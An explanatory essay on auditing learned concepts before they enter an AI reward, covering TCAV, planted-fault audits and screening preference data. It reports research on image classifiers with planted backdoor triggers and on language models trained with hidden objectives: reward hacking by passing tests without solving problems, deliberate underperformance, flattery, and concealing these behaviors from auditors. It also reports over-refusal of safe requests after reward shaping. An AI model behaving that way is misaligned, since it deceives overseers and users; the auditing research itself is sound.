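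Putting a feature into a reward means acting on a concept, and every gap or unexpected activation in the feature becomes part of what the agent pursues. The support company could instead use its SAE for discovery, as researchers do when they screen preference data. Inspectors might find from a feature that many conversations rated as successes end with the customer falling silent. They could then define giving up, have staff mark it in a sample of conversations, and check whether the ratings reward it. If the company trained a detector on those marks and added it to the reward, the inspectors would have to vet the detector separately, because it would be a new learned concept.

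## Audits of models with a deliberately planted fault

Inspectors who reject a feature because they distrust its label usually can't find out whether they were right, because nobody knows exactly what the network learned. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault in a network themselves, so they know the correct answer and can count how many faults an inspector misses. If they also include sound networks, they can count false alarms, which are the sound networks the inspector rejects. A test needs both counts, because an inspector can bring either one to zero by rejecting or approving every network.

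### Testing for a suspected concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets an inspector test whether a network relies on a particular concept. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether an image network uses stripes to recognize zebras. She collects photographs of striped things (30 can be enough) and some random photographs. Software runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped photographs.

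The software then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". Let *f*(*x*) be the activations for a photograph *x*, and let *h* stand for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The directional derivative is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

If the layer had only two units, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), *S* would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because *S* is positive, making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

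Even a random set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They accept the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the expected average for a meaningless direction. In one case, this check removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

For the satisfaction detector, inspectors could collect messages that express thanks and test whether moving toward "thanks" raises the detector's output. They would also want to measure the size of the increase, because the TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative. A concept that barely affects the output can therefore score as high as one that dominates it.

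To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were always correct in one training set and less reliable in the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which cue each had learned. All four relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognize cabs, even the one trained on captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, the preferred cue varied by network. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The cab result also shows that putting a shortcut into the data does not guarantee that a network will learn it, so researchers have to confirm that a planted fault is present.

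Fifty online workers tried to tell from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a model. They were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment did not test whether people do better with TCAV scores.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted shortcuts in networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. Each shortcut linked one class to a visual cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). They called a network faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes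 made it choose the linked class more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

The researchers first assumed that the inspector knows about the cue and has images that contain it. For the tag, they compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty networks' maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the task and which of four saliency methods produced them. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.35. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur even when they tested for it.

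Saliency maps also raised false alarms by marking the tag in sound networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps of sound networks resembled the ideal "tag only" map slightly more (0.76) than those of faulty networks did (0.71). An inspector who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

An inspector who doesn't know about the cue may have no images that contain it. On ordinary images, guided backpropagation produced similar maps for faulty and sound networks, with similarity scores between 0.64 and 0.75. The other three methods' maps differed more, but a difference does not reveal a tag that is absent from the image, and an inspector rarely has a sound copy of the network to compare against. TCAV rankings of ordinary medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not distinguish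 faulty networks from sound ones either. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. One sign of a sound network is that these images belong to the correct class, but the faulty networks did better on this measure than the sound ones.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this.

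Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge networks that classify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
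|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who saw TCAV scores and had been warned about possible shortcuts tended to reject the faulty network. Among those who had not been warned, saliency maps and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, showing some doubt but not rejection. Participants who saw influential training images gave every network a 3, so they seem to have been generally cautious. The warning alone did not help, since people who received it without any of these explanations rated the faulty network higher than the sound one.

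### Finding triggers in image networks

Saliency maps often fail to point out a planted fault, even when the inspector has images that contain it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), most of the 16 attribution methods tested hardly beat a simple edge detector at marking a planted patch. Only occlusion consistently did better. The researchers were more interested in tools that generate images from the network itself, because the inspector can use them without a picture of the fault.

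Researchers trained an image classifier to respond to each of 12 triggers with a particular wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were everyday objects. For example, the classifier learned to label pictures that contained a fork as cicadas. Nine tools each produced ten images per trigger to help people identify it. A separate group of 100 people tested each tool, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

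The best result was 49 percent. If everyone who did not recognize the trigger guessed at random, only about 42 percent actually recognized it:

*k* + (1 − *k*)/8 = 0.49, so *k* ≈ 0.42

Three of the four best tools searched for patches that would cause the wrong label. Two produced synthetic patches with an image generator, and the third, SNAFUE, looked for natural photographs with the same effect. The fourth was a version of feature visualization applied to the output unit for the wrong label. Neither another version of feature visualization nor TABOR, a tool designed to reconstruct triggers, showed convincing success. Visualizing units inside the network worked less well than visualizing its output. Showing people the images from every tool gave the best average result, but its lead was not statistically significant. No tool helped people find the style triggers.

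This task was much easier than approving or rejecting a concept. Participants knew there was a fault and were given eight options that included the right answer. They also never saw a network without a fault, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry in this later competition set a new record on the original task, although the style triggers were still hard to find. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any method they liked. Of the five entries, two found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

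One of the two fully successful entries, by Angus Nicolson, adapts TCAV to need only a concept's name instead of example photographs. Software can then test a long list of words and report those that affect the faulty network much more than an ordinary one. Inspectors no longer have to think of the right concept, as long as it is on the list. The other successful entry also compared the faulty network with a sound one. Inspectors of a learned concept may have only one version of it, and so nothing similar to compare it with.

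### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers have planted objectives and habits in language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent. In another such test, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Human teams are also hard to reuse, because they cannot look for the same fault once they know the answer.

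Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. They built 56 models by planting 14 behaviors, each in four ways. Some of the models flatter users, some agree with users who are wrong, and some favor Russia's interests when discussing policy. The models seldom disclose these behaviors when asked. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses at the planted behavior, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

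With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The most useful tools had a second model write many varied prompts for the audited model and collected the results. Three of these tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on a second group, and on the two groups with more robust training they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

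Interpretability tools could still help a lot in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with two of the prompting tools.

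In other cases, the tool revealed a clue that the agent failed to use. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Summaries of conversations with another model described its enthusiasm growing from message to message, and the agent mistook this for flattery. Other clues misled the agent. When a tool adjusted models' activations to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Human inspectors could make the same mistakes with a feature's label, so a test of an inspection tool has to measure the inspector's final judgment as well as the quality of the evidence.

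*AuditBench* provides no false-alarm rate because all 56 of its models had a planted behavior. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used some of the same models and allowed an AI auditor to conclude that nothing was wrong. After reading three answers from a model, the auditor named at least the topic of the planted behavior 38 percent of the time. The rate rose to 78 percent when the researchers trained another model on the faulty model's ordinary answers and questioned the newly trained model instead.

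An auditor could also raise false alarms about sound models. When the researchers pressed an unaltered model to name its goal, it often invented one, such as keeping users engaged. An AI judge scored 9 percent of its answers as confessions of a secret wish for users to become attached, a behavior the researchers had planted in other models but not in this one.

### Counting misses and false alarms

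The effect of such error rates on an inspection gate depends on how many concepts are bad. Suppose 20 of 1,000 concepts are bad, and an inspector catches 75 percent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. She rejects 15 bad concepts and admits 5. She also rejects 98 of the 980 good ones, so only 15 of her 113 rejections, or 13 percent, are correct.

More generally, let *h* be the share of bad concepts that she catches and *f* the share of good ones that she rejects. Then

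odds that an admitted concept is bad = odds before inspection × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)

In the example, inspection lowers the odds from 20:980 to 5:882, a factor of 3.6. If *h* and *f* are equal, inspection works no better than rejecting concepts at random. If *f* is larger than *h*, the concepts she admits are worse on average than the ones she started with.

The table shows the same calculation with the rates measured for people who used GradCAM in *HIVE*. The last column applies if the company builds a reward from ten of the admitted concepts, chosen at random.

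| Inspector | Bad concepts caught | Good concepts rejected | Bad concepts admitted | Good concepts blocked | Chance that a reward contains a bad concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 18% |
| The inspector in the example | 75% | 10% | 5 | 98 | 6% |
| GradCAM users in *HIVE*, birds | 33% | 28% | 13 | 270 | 17% |

The *HIVE* participants judged single predictions, not concepts, so the last row illustrates the calculation rather than a real gate. It still shows that an inspector can reject hundreds of concepts and leave the reward hardly any safer.

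A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, because the company loses a useful concept but does not train an agent on a bad one. The company might therefore accept a strict inspector. But when 87 percent of her rejections are mistakes, as in the example, engineers will probably press her to reject fewer concepts, and she will then miss more bad ones.

If a second inspector has the same rates as the first, makes mistakes independently, and can veto any concept, only about one bad concept gets through, but the number of good ones blocked rises to 186. The planted-fault studies give reason to doubt that the mistakes would be independent. No tool in the 2023 experiment helped people find the style triggers, and saliency maps and TCAV both worked poorly on the blurred background, so a second inspector with the same tools would probably miss the same faults.

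Companies could test their own inspectors with planted faults, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the inspectors catch 15 of 20 planted faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate is 51 to 91 percent. At those rates, they might let 2 to 10 of the 20 bad concepts in the example into the agent's objective.

### Planted faults and natural ones

These rates apply to real concepts only if inspectors find natural faults about as easily as planted ones. Casper and colleagues suspect natural faults are harder to find, because planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. In their network, the patches and styles caused the wrong label 82 to 100 percent of the time. The everyday objects did so 31 to 43 percent of the time, which may be closer to the rate for a natural shortcut.

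Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a language model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Audit results also depend on how the fault was planted. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. A success rate from one set of planted faults may therefore not apply even to another set of planted faults.

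The most direct evidence on natural faults comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?* They searched for odd behavior in models nobody had tampered with, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

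AI agents then had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also consult one of three tools that read activations, including a sparse autoencoder. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted faults, but none improved the predictions here. This held for both models the agents studied and for agents from three companies. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings did not help either.

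Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the conversation, such as the word "max". The tools' output generally included the cause and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. In one analysis, descriptions of the activations included that connection for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

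The comparison is inexact because these agents predicted the effect of an edit that someone else had proposed, while auditors of planted faults have to discover what is wrong. The agents could also read the conversation, which often revealed the cause, so the tools had less to add. But vetting the satisfaction detector is similar to the agents' task, because the inspectors already know that customers say "thanks" in successful conversations and have to find out whether the detector depends on it.

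Natural shortcuts can also be harder to recognize because they make sense. Once someone notices that a model labels pictures containing a fork as cicadas, the fault is obvious. The Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle aroused no suspicion because a good player would watch the paddle too. But natural shortcuts may in one respect be easier to find than the faults in *AuditBench*, because a detector that has learned the wrong cue has not been trained to deny it.

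A company could make its own test more realistic by planting plausible shortcuts. It could train some copies of the satisfaction detector on conversations in which every satisfied customer says "thanks", others on conversations in which satisfied customers write short messages, and others on balanced data. After confirming which copies had learned a shortcut, it could ask its inspectors which to approve. Their hit rate would still measure only how well they catch the kinds of shortcut the company thought to plant.

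## Screening preference data for concepts before training

By examining training data, inspectors can look for unwanted lessons and remove them before a network learns them. Inspectors of a finished network instead have to infer what it learned from its activations. Researchers have tried screening preference data, which developers use late in training to make a language model's answers more like the ones people want.

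Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. The support company could build such a dataset by having staff compare pairs of draft replies. Its engineers could then fit a reward model to the labels and train the agent to score well on it. Or they could use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and trains the agent to make the chosen replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. Either way, the labels don't show why staff preferred a reply. If staff tended to pick replies that opened with a compliment, compliments would enter the objective without anyone approving them.

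### A reward as a sum of concepts

This kind of training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *π*₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model answers prompt *x* with response *y*, *r* the reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model is then

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two replies, and the second earns one more point of reward. The trained model will write the second reply 2.7 times as often as the first if *β* is 1, and 7.4 times as often if *β* is 0.5.

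Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward in this formula as a bundle of concepts. Let *cᵢ*(*x*, *y*) be a classifier's score for how clearly a response expresses concept *i*, such as "fixes the fault" or "compliments the customer". If the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, the formula becomes

log *π*\*(*y*|*x*) = log *π*₀(*y*|*x*) + (1/*β*) Σ log *cᵢ*(*x*, *y*) + *K*(*x*)

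where *K* is the same for every response to a prompt. Each concept now has its own term, and an inspector could go through the terms and strike out the bad ones. Say two replies fix the fault equally well, but one scores 0.9 for compliments and the other 0.3. With *β* at 1, training makes the flattering reply three times as likely relative to the other. Subtracting the compliment term from the reward removes this advantage and leaves the term for fixing the fault alone.

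The sum is valid only if the concepts are statistically independent. If friendly replies usually contain compliments, subtracting the compliment term also removes some of the reward for friendliness. The inspector also has to find out which concepts the labels reward before subtracting any term.

### What annotators reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first released in October 2025, looked for these concepts in seven public datasets. They represented each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, subtracted one response's list from the other's, and trained a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. It had only 32 features, about four of them active for any pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. The researchers then estimated how each feature affects the chance that response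 A wins:

*P*(A wins) = *σ*(*a* + *bⱼzⱼ* + *gℓ*)

Here *zⱼ* is how much more of feature *j* response A has than response B, and *ℓ* is the difference in their lengths. The formula includes *ℓ* because annotators often favor longer answers. The other letters are constants fitted to the labels. The table shows some of the results, each given as the change in a response's chance of winning when it has more of the concept.

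| Dataset | Concept | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots. Movva and colleagues read the pairs of responses in which the refusal feature was strongest. They found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and visitors had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe one. The researchers swapped the labels of the 1,000 strongest pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would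 give 25 percent, and its other scores did not change significantly. Inspection clearly helped, but the corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety test, and nobody trained a chatbot on it.

The result for sustainability is harder to interpret. The examples suggest that the annotators disliked these answers because they went off topic, since the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. An inspector who read the label would probably conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, although 75 percent of them described themselves as politically center or left. Even if the annotators objected only to off-topic answers, a model trained on their preferences could learn to avoid sustainability when someone asks about it. An inspector could therefore misjudge what the model would learn from the feature, even though the label describes it correctly.

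Approval of a concept in one dataset doesn't extend to others. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to make assistants helpful and harmless. Developers often mix such datasets. Annotators also disagreed within a dataset. In Community Alignment, they strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

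The readable features also miss some of what a reward model can learn from the labels. On average, they achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting the labels, with 93 percent on LMArena but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF. Someone who vetted every named concept in HH-RLHF would therefore have seen less than a third of what a reward model can learn from it. Other tools may show less. For example, a method that asks a language model to propose principles behind the labels did not find the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena.

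### Forecasting what a model will learn

Movva and colleagues described the data, and tested what a reward model learned from it after they had corrected the labels. Bhalla and colleagues, a group from the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and forecast how a language model would change. They used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Rules and AI judges, not human annotators, picked most of the winners in it, so its labels may contain preferences that no person ever held. (AI judges have systematic biases, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports that SAEs reveal their preferences in more interpretable form than the other methods it compared.)

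The SAE in this case reads the activations of the model that the developers are about to train, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It has about 65,000 features, and single features are often too narrow to describe a behavior. The main procedure, which the researchers call feature-conditioned, therefore starts by grouping them:

1. Software puts features that tend to be active on the same texts into clusters. This gave 814 clusters, each standing for something like "refusal" or "religious doctrine".
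2. It sorts the preference pairs into 512 groups according to which clusters are active in either response, ignoring which response won.
3. For each pair and cluster, it takes the share of the cluster's features that are active only in the chosen response and subtracts the share active only in the rejected one.
4. It averages this difference within each group of pairs and subtracts the average for all the other pairs.
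5. It ranks the combinations of group and cluster, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, writes labels for them.
6. A person browses the ranking, the labels and the underlying examples in an interactive viewer.

Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features. In one pair, two are active only in the chosen response and seven only in the rejected one, so the pair's score is (2 − 7)/10 = −0.5. If scores average −0.3 for pairs about dangerous requests and 0 elsewhere, the forecast is that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Without the subtraction in step 4, most features could look preferred simply because chosen responses were longer. Step 2 ignores which response won because using that information would build the difference into the groups.

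There are 814 × 512 combinations, or more than 400,000, so some large differences will arise by chance. The software removes very small clusters and groups, splits the data in half, and keeps a combination only if its difference has the same sign in both halves. Half of all chance differences would pass that check. Ranking combinations by the smaller of their two differences gives better protection. But a person will read only the top of the list, and may miss a rare or subtle lesson ranked far below it.

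A second procedure, called prompt-conditioned, finds the prompts that most strongly express a topic, then compares how chosen and rejected responses differ on those prompts with how they differ on the rest. An inspector needs this comparison to judge a concept like refusal, which is desirable for dangerous requests but annoying for harmless ones.

To test the forecasts, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The feature-conditioned forecasts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much the clusters changed (*R*² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned forecasts accounted for 58 percent. The second figure is lower partly because many topics each make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to noticeably affect the model.

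An *R*² of 0.9 is high, and no other inspector in these cases had such an accurate forecast of what training would do, but it is limited evidence for a gate. The prompts came from Dolci itself, so the test did not include unfamiliar situations. DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas an agent that writes its own replies and trains on a reward model's scores can reach outputs unlike anything in the data. Finally, the same SAE supplied both the forecast and the measurement, so the *R*² does not test whether the concept labels are correct. It would have been the same if GPT-5-mini had labeled the refusal cluster "politeness".

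The forecasts led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm without the SAE. The viewer showed that many of Dolci's chosen responses complied with unsafe requests. After preference training, the model's average score on standard safety tests fell from 0.849 to 0.758, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7 to 21.7 percent. The prompt-conditioned view revealed four odder lessons: flatter people who ask about physics, write crude fan fiction, recognize well-known AI benchmarks, and add web links to answers on sensitive subjects. All four behaviors increased after training. Bhalla and colleagues present these as their most interesting and egregious finds, so they don't show how often the method succeeds, and there is no count of the harmful lessons the viewer missed.

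### Who checked the labels

Bhalla and colleagues themselves browsed the examples to check GPT-5-mini's labels. They knew the method well and were looking for striking results, so their check is weak evidence of how well an ordinary inspector would do. An SAE label can fit a feature's top examples and still be wrong for others, but here an inspector can read the preference pairs before deciding.

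Movva and colleagues asked three machine-learning researchers who had not worked on the project to rate 47 concepts that predicted the labels. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The reviewers judged whether a concept's meaning was clear and whether they would explore it further, but not whether the feature behind it responded to that concept.

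To test each description, a language model read 300 pairs of responses and marked which response in each pair fitted the description better. The average correlation between its marks and the feature's actual values was 0.33. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset had a description with a statistically significant correlation, but with 300 pairs a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description can pass and still miss most of what its feature captures. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading examples across the whole range of a feature's values.

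Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred a response, and their explanations offer some support for the features. An AI judge found that 60.4 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features chosen at random.

Larger dictionaries make human checking impractical. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built a reward model directly on SAE features and sorted them by whether they went with or against human preference. It used GPT-4o to interpret the features because there were too many for people to read. The concepts in that reward have descriptions, but a screening step would still need someone to check them.

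### Four ways to strike out a concept

Once an inspector has rejected a concept, developers have to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four methods, including filtering, steering and inoculation prompting. Filtering removes the pairs, or single words, that reward the concept. Steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, so the model already expresses the concept and learning it brings no further benefit. Inoculation prompting adds a request such as "use emoji liberally" to the training prompts for the same purpose. The model can then learn to use emoji when someone asks, and developers leave the request out after training.

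The fourth method, reward shaping, changes the quantity that DPO minimizes for each pair:

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*Δ + *λ*(*s*₊ − *s*₋))

The pressure that a pair puts on the model is proportional to 1 − *σ*(*β*Δ + *λ*(*s*₊ − *s*₋)), where Δ measures how far training has already raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the chosen and rejected responses' scores for the unwanted concept. At the start of training Δ is zero, so the pressure would be 0.5 without the added term *λ*(*s*₊ − *s*₋). If the chosen response has much more of the unwanted concept and the added term equals 2, the pressure falls to 0.12. If the rejected response has more of it and the term equals −2, the pressure rises to 0.88. Reward shaping thus weakens pairs that favor the concept and strengthens pairs that count against it, while filtering can only delete pairs.

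The researchers first tried the methods on traits they had planted themselves. They rewrote about 5 percent of the training data to be, for example, overconfident, very formal or full of goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of tests. All four methods reduced the traits substantially, though deleting single words worked less well for traits that run through a whole answer, such as formality. Because the researchers already knew what they had planted, this tested only whether the methods could remove traits.

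Removal was less precise with real data. Dolci makes models overuse bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers targeted one of these at a time and counted all five in the model's answers. Most methods also reduced the untargeted styles. A probe trained to detect bold type apparently responded to decorated text in general, so filtering with it removed a broader concept than its name suggests. SAE features had fewer side effects but removed less of the targeted style, probably because the SAE had split "bold" into several narrow features and the researchers used only one. An inspector who rejects a concept therefore can't assume that the model will lose that concept and nothing else.

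### Restoring the safeguards

For the safeguards, the researchers built a separate refusal detector from the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, rather than using the SAE cluster that had prompted the concern. This follows Peng and colleagues' advice to discover concepts with SAEs and act on them by other means. They calculated every score once, on a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, so the model being trained couldn't change its scores by changing its activations.

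The table shows the best setting for each of two methods. Each cell gives the rate of harmful responses, followed by the share of safe requests that the model answered. The first three models were trained on Dolci and the last on a similar dataset.

| Model | Before preference training | After | After, with 5% of pairs filtered out | After, with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
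| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Bhalla and colleagues favor reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses the most. But it left three of the four models refusing 14 to 20 percent of safe requests, compared with 1 to 2 percent after ordinary preference training. The data had taught the models to stop refusing harmless requests, which was useful, but also to comply with dangerous ones. A single refusal score doesn't distinguish these lessons, so using it to shape the reward reverses both. Filtering looks like the better compromise here, since it returned harmful responses to their original level or lower and kept most of the gain on safe requests.

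Steering experiments showed that a concept can change during training. The researchers first tried to strengthen refusal by pushing the model's activations away from it on the chosen responses, so that the model would have to learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. Because the data rewarded compliance, the model instead came to depend less on the refusal direction, and subtracting that direction had less effect on compliance after training than before. An inspector who had approved the direction before this experiment would have approved something that then lost part of its function. Steering toward refusal on the rejected responses worked better, because it accounted for the refusals in those responses and left less for the model to learn. On the 70B model, the first version barely changed the safety score (0.779, compared with 0.775 for ordinary preference training), while the second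 raised it to 0.864.

### Lessons that survive their examples

The four context-specific behaviors were the hardest to prevent. The table shows the best attempt to prevent each one on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 test prompts per behavior. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Behavior | Before preference training | After | Best attempt to prevent it | Share of the increase prevented |
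|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Writes crude fan fiction (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Invents web links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Flatters people who ask about physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. It came from a simple text filter that dropped every pair whose chosen response contained a web address, nearly 4 percent of the data. The filter prevented just 15 percent of the increase in invented links. Reward shaping had little effect on the links at any strength.

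For fan fiction and benchmarks, the researchers also deleted the group of examples that the viewer had flagged, but both behaviors ended up slightly more common than with no intervention. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar fan fiction in the data from an earlier training stage, so the model already produced such writing, and other preference pairs that rewarded related writing could strengthen the tendency. General flattery also predated preference training. Reward shaping brought it back to roughly its earlier level but no lower, and strong settings made the model worse at other tasks.

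In these failures, people had found a bad lesson, described it correctly and rejected it, but the model learned it anyway. Screening preference data controls only what enters at that stage, and the model can also learn a concept from earlier data or from examples that nobody would think to flag.

Deleting examples can also discard something useful. In one of the physics pairs, a person complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The chosen response calls the concern "profoundly valid", then promises a clear, physical definition. The rejected response gives a short definition, then praises its own accuracy. Most people would agree with the label, even with the flattery in the chosen response. Deleting the pair would lose a reasonable judgment about what makes a good explanation.

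### Choosing what each example teaches

It would be better to keep a preference pair and learn only the good part. Goodfire calls this approach intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* is the company's case for its own research program, and much of it concerns methods that do not exist yet. It compares ordinary training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering.

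Its main example is a text containing arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Before the model changes, software can calculate the gradient, the direction in which training would push its activations, and compare it with the direction of each active SAE feature to list the features that the text would strengthen. Here, the list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A person who wanted only the arithmetic could then select it from the list. Goodfire concedes that simpler methods, such as rewriting the texts, can remove pirate speech, but these require extra data.

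Goodfire warns that carrying out the selection by deleting the pirate direction from each update fails, because the model can still learn pirate speech in other ways. Suppose the amount of pirate speech in an answer is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two quantities inside the model, and the amount in the training texts is 10. Ordinary training would raise both, to about *a* = 4 and *b* = 2. If developers hold *a* at zero, training still rewards pirate speech, so it keeps raising *b* until it reaches 10. Explaining a concept away avoids this in principle, because it removes the reward for learning the concept without restricting how the model can change. The first steering experiment showed that whether this works in practice depends on how developers do it.

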